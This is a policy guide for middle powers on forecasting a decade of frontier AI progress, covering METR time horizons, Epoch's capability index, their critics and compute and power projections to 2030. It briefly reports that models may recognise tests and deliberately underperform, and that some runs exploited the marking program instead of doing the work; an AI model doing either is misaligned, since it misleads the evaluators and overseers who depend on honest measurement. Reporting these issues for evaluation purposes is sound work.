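# Forecasting a decade of frontier AI progress: a guide for middle powers

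## What the expectation says and how to split it into claims that can be checked

Companies in the United States and China build almost all frontier artificial intelligence (AI) systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Other countries have to plan around systems they do not make, and most of their plans start from a forecast of how those systems will develop over the next ten years or so. Anton Leicht, a policy writer and now a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, stated that forecast in one sentence in February 2025. He wrote that AI capabilities would keep rising rapidly over the next decade, driven mostly by private US and Chinese companies with support from their national governments. He called this a "conservative consensus position" among people working in frontier AI.

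Strategies that recommend different things share this starting point. Leicht used it to argue that countries outside the two leaders should specialise in industrial bottlenecks. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) recommends that they compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, which presumes that someone else keeps supplying it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends joint procurement and pooled computing, on the ground that no such country can match the leaders in every area. Chatham House, the London policy institute, starts from the same gap but notes that sceptics doubt both the timeline and the scale of the change. The consensus is therefore limited to a particular group, and many of its members have a commercial stake in the answer. Leicht reports in *The Awareness Gap* that visits from the heads of AI companies have left many European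 policymakers more wary of grand claims.

A country that builds no frontier models still needs its own forecast, because its decisions have long lead times and others control the supply of models. According to Brookings, a US export-control directive in June 2026 required the American company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls. Allied countries could in theory build an alternative together, but Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organisation, that a joint frontier project would cost them about $500 billion over four years, and that any cheaper route to independence is a bet that the frontier will matter less than feared. A government makes such a bet even if it never writes down its forecast.

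### Which countries are middle powers

These countries are usually called "middle powers", but political scientists have never agreed on what the term means. Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, traces the idea to the sixteenth-century diplomat Giovanni Botero, who meant states strong enough to stand without help, and finds no accepted criteria or list today. Patrick suggests most of the G20 apart from the United States and China as a rough set, but concedes that several members would object, since India expects to be a great power, and Britain and France were great powers and keep their seats on the UN Security Council. *Rethinking middle powers as a category of practice* studies how states anxious about their status use the label, rather than trying to define it. Elbridge Colby, the US Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, makes the more practical objection that these countries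 have no coherent basis for acting together, which GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* takes up.

Writers on AI use narrower definitions. Leicht means most advanced economies other than the two leaders. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) drops the wealth test and classifies jurisdictions by whether they host a frontier developer and, if not, whether their market or rules still give them some influence. This definition includes Kenya and Nigeria. A contributor to the GMF collection looks instead for a critical niche in a technology supply chain, such as Taiwan's chip production or the Dutch lithography machines needed to make advanced chips. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands is a G20 member in its own right, so using G20 membership as a shortcut leaves out two of the countries with the most leverage.

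For judging the forecast, a middle power is best defined as an advanced or large economy, other than the United States and China, that does not build the most capable models. But under this definition, the claim that no middle power builds frontier AI could never be false, because if Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada trained a frontier model, its home country would no longer count as a middle power. Listing the countries by name beforehand would make the claim testable.

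### The terms the forecast depends on

Training an AI model sets its weights, which are the strengths of the connections in a large numerical network. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that meet a goal and penalises it for outputs that don't. This method suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

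Inference means running a finished model, for customers or for further research. Developers have recently achieved much better results by letting models work longer on each problem during inference, so a country that gets a model for free still needs chips and electricity to use it well.

Compute is the calculation done in both stages, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Schwab and colleagues take their threshold for a frontier model from a 2025 Californian law, which sets it at 10^26 operations of training. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them would need almost four months at full speed to reach the threshold. Because the threshold is fixed, models well behind the best will cross it as training runs grow, whereas "frontier" in Leicht's sentence always means the best models that exist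 at the time.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and adapt it, and the developer cannot withdraw it or monitor how people use it.

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks become less useful over time. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives the example of GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science on which the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. That leaves almost no room to distinguish between the best models. Models also sometimes memorise published answers during training.

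Doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its present rate of growth. If the doubling time is T months, the quantity multiplies by 2^(12/T) in a year, so a doubling time of six months means 2^2, or fourfold, yearly growth. The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so something that triples every year doubles about every 7.6 months.

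Small differences in the doubling time, T, produce very large differences in a ten-year forecast. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Doubling every seven months multiplies that length by 3.3 in a year and by about 145,000 in ten years. Doubling every four months multiplies it by eight in a year and by about a billion in ten. Neither ten-year figure is a sensible prediction, and a forecaster who extends a curve that far should say which doubling time they have in effect chosen.

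### The five claims

Leicht's sentence contains five claims: AI capabilities will rise, the rise will be fast, it will last about ten years, private firms in the United States and China will produce it, and their governments will support those firms. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The safest claim is that capabilities will rise at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that most experts expect continued improvement. The claim would be in doubt if, for a year or more, new models failed to beat their predecessors on difficult tests that the developers had never seen. A flat score on GPQA Diamond would not count against it, because the best models already score near the maximum. Even private test results need careful interpretation, because models may recognise that they are being tested and could deliberately underperform, as the UN panel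 warns.

"Rapidly" has no number attached in the original, so no observation can refute it. The planner has to choose a measure and a threshold in advance. One workable rule is that progress counts as rapid while the length of software task a model can complete doubles at least once a year, and that two consecutive years below that rate refute the claim. A health ministry or a robot manufacturer should pick a measure closer to its own work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes capabilities as "jagged", with expert-level results in some subjects alongside failures at basic tasks, so rapid progress in programming is weak evidence of rapid progress in a hospital or a factory.

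The ten-year horizon is the least supported part of the expectation. The decade is counted from February 2025 and ends in early 2035, so a ministry that repeats the phrase "the next decade" at the end of 2026 extends the forecast by almost two years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects investment to drive progress through 2030, but notes substantial uncertainty even about that, and sets out four OECD scenarios that range from stagnation to acceleration. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal ties the outlook to whether scaling laws hold. These laws describe the regular improvements that have followed from larger models, more data and more compute. Early warning signs would include a lasting fall in spending on chips and data centres, or much larger training runs that bring much smaller gains than the fitted formulas imply.

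The third claim could also fail for political reasons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) outlines a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt advances towards AI far beyond human ability and verify that they had stopped. If the two governments signed and enforced a similar agreement, the claim would fail on a known date. It could also fail because progress is faster than expected. Segal reports that many leaders of frontier companies think superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if the scaling laws hold. In that case, a plan based on ten years of fast, steady improvement would allow for far too little change.

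The fourth claim covers both nationality and ownership. The UN panel counted 59 notable models from US institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world, and 91% of all notable models came from private firms. "Notable" is a looser class than frontier, so the 13 models from elsewhere do not mean that a third country has caught up. Evidence against the claim would include a frontier model from a developer outside the US and China, a leading system trained by a state laboratory, or a Chinese industry that had fallen years behind. Ownership may change gradually. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) says that US companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI, but that the government might become more closely intertwined with them. A practical test is whether companies or officials decide when to train a model and who may use it.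 If officials routinely make those decisions, "private" is no longer a useful description, even if private investors still own the company.

"Support" is the vaguest word in Leicht's sentence. The US government has given four AI companies military awards with a ceiling of $200 million. According to Segal, it has also labelled one of the four, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk after a quarrel over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while Anthropic's Claude model was supporting American operations in Iran. In China, Segal writes, the Communist Party is clearly in command and steers private effort towards state goals. The claim can be checked if "support" means that government action, on balance, makes the next model easier to train. Binding limits on training would count against it, as would a sustained refusal of power connections or building permits. The June 2026 directive would not clearly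 count against it, because it restricted who could use the models. Leicht's sentence does not cover foreign access, so a middle power whose plan needs access is relying on a sixth claim and should estimate its probability separately.

### Capability, diffusion and impact

All five claims concern what models can do and who makes them. Leicht went on to say that such progress would make AI a possible driver of growth and a central tool of national security. That is a further inference, which people often make without noticing. Three questions need separate answers: what the models can do (capability), how widely people and organisations use them (diffusion), and what that use does to an economy or an army (impact). The UN panel describes the process in more detail, from technology to access, adoption, diffusion and economic outcomes, and a problem at any stage may delay the later ones.

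Adoption takes skills, usable data, reorganised work and someone willing to bear the risk. A speaker in CFR's *The AI Trilemma* lists questions that slow companies down, such as whether customers must agree to the use of their data and who is liable when something goes wrong. AI screening for diabetic eye disease has reached more than 600,000 people in India. It saved many people's sight because an existing care network could treat those it flagged.

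Even widespread use of AI has no fixed effect on jobs. The UN panel compares a relative employment decline of roughly 15% among Americans aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations with Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It attributes the difference to institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers in exposed jobs, so it is not fully comparable with the broader Danish result.

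How much a lead in capability matters depends on the use. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that a model near the frontier is enough for most purposes, from manufacturing to shipping. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that it is not enough for cyberattack and financial trading, where the opponent's AI sets the standard. Both can be true, and an economics ministry and a defence ministry in the same country may reasonably care about different parts of the forecast. Flat productivity figures do not show that models have stalled, and a spectacular test result is not a basis for next year's growth projection.

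### The odds of all five together

An expectation that combines several claims can be unlikely even if each claim is likely. If five claims each have an 80% chance of holding and are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Independence is a strong assumption, though, and without it the chance could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. In general, the chance that all the claims hold is at most the chance of the least likely one, and at least 100% minus the sum of their chances of failure (or zero, if that sum exceeds 100%).

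| Chance of each claim | All five, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 75% | 95% |
| 90% | 59% | 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 33% | 0% | 80% |

These claims are not independent. If the second holds, so does the first, because capabilities cannot rise fast without rising. A collapse in investment would reduce both the speed and the duration of progress, and a US–Chinese halt would reduce those and government support. Shared causes like these make the probability that all the claims hold higher than the product of their separate probabilities. Other links lower it. Faster progress strengthens the security case for a state takeover, so the fourth claim is less likely to hold if the second does. Leicht expressed concern in a 2025 essay about state-run projects that guard the best models.

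A planner can handle this by estimating the probability of each claim on the condition that the earlier ones have held. Suppose the planner gives 98% to some rise, 90% to the rise being fast, 60% to the fast rise lasting ten years, 85% to private US and Chinese firms staying in charge throughout, and 90% to government support. The product is about 40%. These figures are only illustrative, but a planner can use the same calculation to decide where to spend effort. Raising the third figure from 60% to 80% would increase the product to 54%, while complete certainty about government support would increase it only to 45%.

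Few plans depend on all five claims. A hospital system that intends to buy better diagnostic software needs capabilities to keep rising and suppliers to keep selling, but whether a company or a state trained the model does not matter to it. A fund that buys shares in American AI firms depends heavily on the fourth claim. The relevant probability for any plan is the probability that the claims it would fail without are all true.

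## Measure how fast frontier AI is improving now

Forecasters measure the pace of AI progress mostly with figures from two organisations. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, estimates how long a task an AI model can complete. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. Both sets of figures show frontier models improving faster since 2024 than before, mainly in software and mathematics. Critics dispute the size of METR's figures, what they mean outside a test, and how far ahead anyone can project them.

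### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that AI agents, which are models with tools to act over many steps, are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

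The method starts with a set of tasks. The version METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A typical task is to write a function or train a classifier. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR then pays professionals to do the tasks and times them. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that around four people attempt a typical task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. For example, successful attempts of one hour and four hours give √(1 × 4), or two hours, while an ordinary average gives two and a half. For 29% of the tasks,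 METR had too few valid timings and used an expert's estimate of the time instead.

Each model attempts every task six times. Staff look for runs in which the model exploited the marking program instead of doing the work, and rescore them. METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the human time for the task. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number α rises with the model's ability, and β measures how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the task length at which log₂(t) = α/β. At 80% the odds are four to one, so the 80% horizon is the length at which log₂(t) = (α − ln 4)/β, which is always shorter.

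The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be large. In late 2025, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.4 doublings, which makes β about 0.41. With that value, the curve puts the model's chance of completing a 16-hour task at one in three.

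A 50% horizon describes a model's average success on tasks of about that length, and results on individual tasks can vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 80% horizon is also a weaker measurement than it looks. METR (2026) points out that a two-parameter curve cannot fit results on short and long tasks separately, so a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

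The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and draw a straight line through the points. The slope gives the doubling time. The method estimates the horizons without using release dates, so it does not force the points onto a line, but they have stayed close to one. Nguyen and Fithian criticise other parts of the method but do not challenge the exponential growth.

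### From seven months to 3.6

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When it was published, the best models could complete tasks that take people roughly an hour.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The doubling time over the whole period stayed at about seven months (196 days), but newer models had improved much faster than that average. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the revision, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on compute.

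By spring, the models were becoming too capable for the tasks to measure reliably. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an uncertainty interval from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

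*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced METR's replacement in November, which adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. On tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. The slowdown expected in the January analysis had not appeared.

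The seven-month figure is an average over the years since 2019, while the 3.6-month figure describes recent models, so the two don't conflict. A forecast for next year should rely mainly on the recent rate, but a forecast for several years has to allow for the possibility that this rate is temporary.

### What a point on Epoch's index means

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the ceiling of any single benchmark by joining many of them on one scale. It uses item response theory, a family of statistical methods that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In the version that Epoch spells out for a companion index of mathematics, the chance that model i answers question j correctly is

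1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once. Models that took both an old benchmark and a new one tie the two together, so the scale can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they share no useful test.

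The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. One point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models and does not mean one percent more questions answered or useful work done. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does, so a rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement as one from 150 to 160.

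Allowing for that, the index still shows that progress has sped up. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best models without reasoning. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and GPT-4.5, the last leading model without reasoning, scored 137.6 almost two years later. The best reasoning models have gone from 136.6 with o1-mini to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5, released 21 months later in June 2026.

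A quarter with little progress is weak evidence of a slowdown, because scores don't rise steadily. Between then and mid-August, when the trend stood at 164.5, no model that Epoch scored beat Fable 5. The same thing happened in autumn 2025. GPT-5 Pro scored two points below the trend in October, but new models were back on it by December.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the change of pace was real. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series and checked how well each one predicted the later part. Two straight lines best described the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and growth two to three times as fast afterwards. Several curves that accelerate continuously did almost as well. Progress had not sped up on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to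 submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch warns that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have focused their training.

As a rule of thumb, among models that METR has tested, a gain of about five ECI points goes with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, reasonably close to METR's figure of 3.6 months. This agreement makes an error peculiar to one organisation somewhat less likely, but the two could still share an error because both measures lean towards the same kinds of task. Progress inside the companies may also be faster than public models suggest. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic put the company's current rate of progress at about twice the earlier one.

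### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to ordinary commercial work. It tested AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort. The same table gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the latest top score would be about half as high without this one new model.

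This is the best evidence here that recent progress extends beyond tests a computer can mark. But it can't be used to estimate a doubling time, because the score can't go above 100%. The score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, or about four doublings, and two more would take it past that limit. Scores like this usually rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they near the limit. The last projects left may also be the hardest.

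### One year ahead, and ten

Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the two doubling times give these horizons:

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | about 270 hours | about 2,700 hours | about 290 billion hours |
| 7 months | about 89 hours | about 290 hours | about 3.9 million hours |

The one-year figures equal nearly seven working weeks at the faster rate and just over two at the slower. At either rate, models would have at least even odds of completing a two-week software task by late 2027. For a six-week task, the answer depends on the rate, and forecasters should say so.

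Over ten years, the faster rate multiplies the horizon about 10 billion times, compared with the 145,000 times given earlier for a seven-month doubling time. At 2,000 hours per working year, the slower rate leads to tasks that would take a person almost 2,000 working years, and the faster rate to tasks that would take about 146 million. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that people could not simply split up and do in parallel, so a thousand one-hour problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task. Nobody could time a person on a 2,000-year task, or say what such a task would be. The two results differ by a factor of about 75,000, though both start from the same measurement and use doubling times that METR has published.

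More data of the same kind would not settle which curve to extend. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable growth models to METR's results and found that they described the past about equally well but disagreed strongly about the future. The choice of scale matters too. Ten more years at 14 points a year would add 140 points to the ECI, seven times the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. That sounds far less dramatic than a 10-billion-fold increase, but both come from extending a recent trend in a straight line, the first on a linear scale and the second on a logarithmic one. Forecasting 2035 therefore requires knowing what produces the growth and whether it can continue.

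### Errors in the level and errors in the rate

For a ten-year plan, an error in METR's doubling time matters far more than an error that makes all its horizons too long by the same factor. If every horizon is too long by a factor of k, the doubling time is still correct, and any given capability arrives log₂(k) doubling times later than forecast. A tenfold overstatement therefore means a delay of 12 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or 23 months if it is seven months. If the doubling time itself is wrong, the forecast error grows every year.

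#### Tasks that a computer can mark

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too unlike real work to support the conclusions people draw from them. A program scores the tasks, they involve no other people or agents, few require careful use of scarce resources, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. METR lists the same differences, and says that its agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. It suggests interpreting the horizons by comparison with a person new to a project, such as a recent hire.

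So the level is too high for most jobs, and METR agrees. It is harder to say whether the growth rate is also too high. Models may be improving fastest on the kind of task that METR and Epoch can measure, because reinforcement learning favours checkable answers. METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons were very different. Witkin answered on Transformer that those tests share the same faults: annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are no more realistic, and developers tune their models for all of them.

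METR's November update tried to measure judgement directly. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR does rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where models a year earlier were clearly below it. Two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish. The 3.6-month figure therefore applies to checkable tasks, and extending it to scientific judgement or policy advice is a guess.

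#### Few people, uncertain times

The human timings are another weak point. Witkin calls METR's sample of people very small and biased towards METR's own peers. Longer tasks make the problem worse, because each timing may take a professional several days.

METR's estimates of how long tasks take people have known biases in both directions. Its testers earn $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses for success and speed, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that METR expects this to push the times towards the fastest a person could manage. Counting only successful attempts also shortens the times, because people who would have needed longest are more likely to give up. But an expert who already knows the project would often be much quicker than an outsider, which makes METR's times too long. If a bias is equal for short and long tasks, it changes only the level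 of the measured time horizon, but if it grows with the length of the task, it would distort the doubling time as well.

Statistical choices add further uncertainty. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which reduced recent horizons by up to 20% and older ones by less. A 20% reduction equals about five weeks of progress at the present rate. Running each model six times on a task helps less than one might expect, because later attempts usually give the same result as the first. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that METR's approach implies. A precise estimate therefore requires more tasks.

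Another critic thinks METR understates progress. People also fail more often on longer tasks, and *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that holding models to the same success rate at every length hides how quickly they are catching up with people. Its estimated horizons change greatly with the choice of human comparison, but the estimated date at which models match people on these tasks changes much less, from early to late 2026. One would expect this when growth is fast, because an error in the level then shifts the date only a little.

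#### Longer is not always harder

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the results of 26 AI models by replacing the straight line with a flexible fitted curve that could only rise or stay level. Difficulty barely increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

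Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line on all 12 of the scores they used. It substantially changed the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, in some cases beyond METR's margin of error. These are mostly old models, and the error has little effect on the long-run trend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these estimates matched METR's published figures almost exactly. The chart may therefore be a good record of ability, but a somewhat misleading one because its axis is labelled in human time.

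The problem for forecasters is that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with task length beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks METR had at the time. If 100-hour tasks turn out to be hardly harder for AI than 30-hour ones, horizons will jump without much change in ability. If they are far harder, horizons will stall even as models continue to improve. METR's November update partly addresses this concern. It added much longer tasks and still found a doubling time close to the roughly four months that the older set gave for recent models, but it provides no evidence about tasks that take several months.

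#### Work inside OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* makes the broadest criticism, based on actual use. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often AI agents complete the tasks their own staff give them. After adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Horizons inferred from the ECI and METR's tests are 41 and 33 times as long. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

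This is a strong objection to the level. Part of the gap was expected, since METR acknowledges that an expert in the field might do its tasks up to ten times faster, but a factor of 33 is well beyond that. It equals about five doublings, which would take 18 months at the faster rate and almost three years at the slower. A shift of that size would affect a business plan for 2027 more than a forecast for the decade.

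The claim about growth would matter more, and OpenAI's data give it mixed support. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we apply METR's formula to those four percentages, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes. It therefore doubles every five months, which is between METR's two rates. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, and at that pace would take around 18 months to double. The calculation is rough, especially for the 80% horizon, which is far shorter than the tasks used to estimate it. Still, it suggests that Naam and METR can both be right, because agents are quickly getting better at long tasks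 they used to fail but only slowly becoming dependable on short ones.

The mix of tasks may also have changed. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says OpenAI cautions that its staff may hand over different work as models improve. Success rates will understate progress if staff hand over harder problems, and overstate it if staff learn which requests work. The report also says that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, so the company's models were not slowing down on benchmarks while their 80% horizon on real work barely moved.

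Success rates in OpenAI's figures also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A single time horizon for "research" doesn't show this variation, and one for a whole economy would leave out more.

This affects the test for rapid progress suggested earlier, which is whether the length of software task a model can complete doubles at least once a year. METR's data pass easily. OpenAI's data pass at a 50% success rate but, by the rough calculation above, fail at 80%. A planner who uses the test therefore has to fix the success rate in advance, and should base it on how much harm a mistake would do. A 50% rate is enough where a person checks every result and can easily discard the failures. A tax office or hospital that wants to run AI without such checks needs a rate far above 80%, but METR does not publish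 horizons at 99% because measuring them would take many more tasks.

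## Project the money, chips and electricity

AI capabilities have grown alongside a very fast increase in compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. A forecast to 2035 therefore depends on how long money, chips and electricity can keep growing at such rates. The present pace looks sustainable through 2027 and perhaps somewhat longer, but it can't last the decade because the spending would soon outgrow the economy.

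### From revenue to running chips

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from subscriptions and from businesses that pay for each use of a model. They rent most of their computers from cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The cloud companies buy the chips and put up the buildings, using loans, share sales and profits from their other businesses. This spending on assets that last for years is called capital expenditure. The chips need cooling and a power connection before they can train or run models.

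A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Construction takes about two years, so developers have to commit to capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how too much capacity reduces a company's margins and too little drives its customers to rivals.

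Any link in this chain can hold up the rest. Customers may stop increasing their spending, or lenders may doubt that developers will repay them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two, rather than the processors themselves. US export controls restrict who may buy the best chips. A finished building may wait for a connection to the grid. Easing one limit helps only until another takes its place, so a forecast for a given year should identify which link will be slowest.

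### Two projections to 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then, roughly 10,000 times the compute behind GPT-4. It looked at four possible limits and estimated the largest run that each would allow:

| Limit | Largest feasible training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
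|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency limits training because some steps must happen in sequence, and each takes a minimum time no matter how many chips a company owns.

The study projected that power would be the first constraint on training runs. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips and needed 27 megawatts. A run 5,000 times larger would need far less than 5,000 times the power, because chips would become about four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic would double the efficiency again, and the run would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or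 6 gigawatts.

The study left open whether anyone would pay for this. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, examined the economics in more detail. If trends at the time continued, a cluster for training the best models would cost more than $100 billion by 2030 and support training runs of about 10^29 FLOP. Developers' revenue would justify the expense if it kept growing at its recent rate. According to the report, power shortages were unlikely to delay training before 2028 and could be solved after that. Investors might still stop paying, but there was little sign of it.

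Nobody can score these projections yet, and developers now disclose too little for outsiders to follow the largest training runs. Data centre capacity allows a rougher check. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If it ran at 40% of its theoretical speed for 100 days (an illustrative assumption), it would perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The training run projected in 2024 would need almost 40 times as much, or a little over five doublings. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a single site could handle the run around the end of 2029.

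Announced plans imply slower growth than the trend. The largest site on Epoch's list for the next few years is Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. Growth from 1.5 million to 3.7 million in 14 months is a doubling every 11 months, which would delay the run to mid-2031. Companies could make up the difference by linking several sites or training for longer. The list is also incomplete, since Epoch tracks an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The 2030 projections still look reachable, but with little room for delay.

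### Supply and demand in late 2026

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

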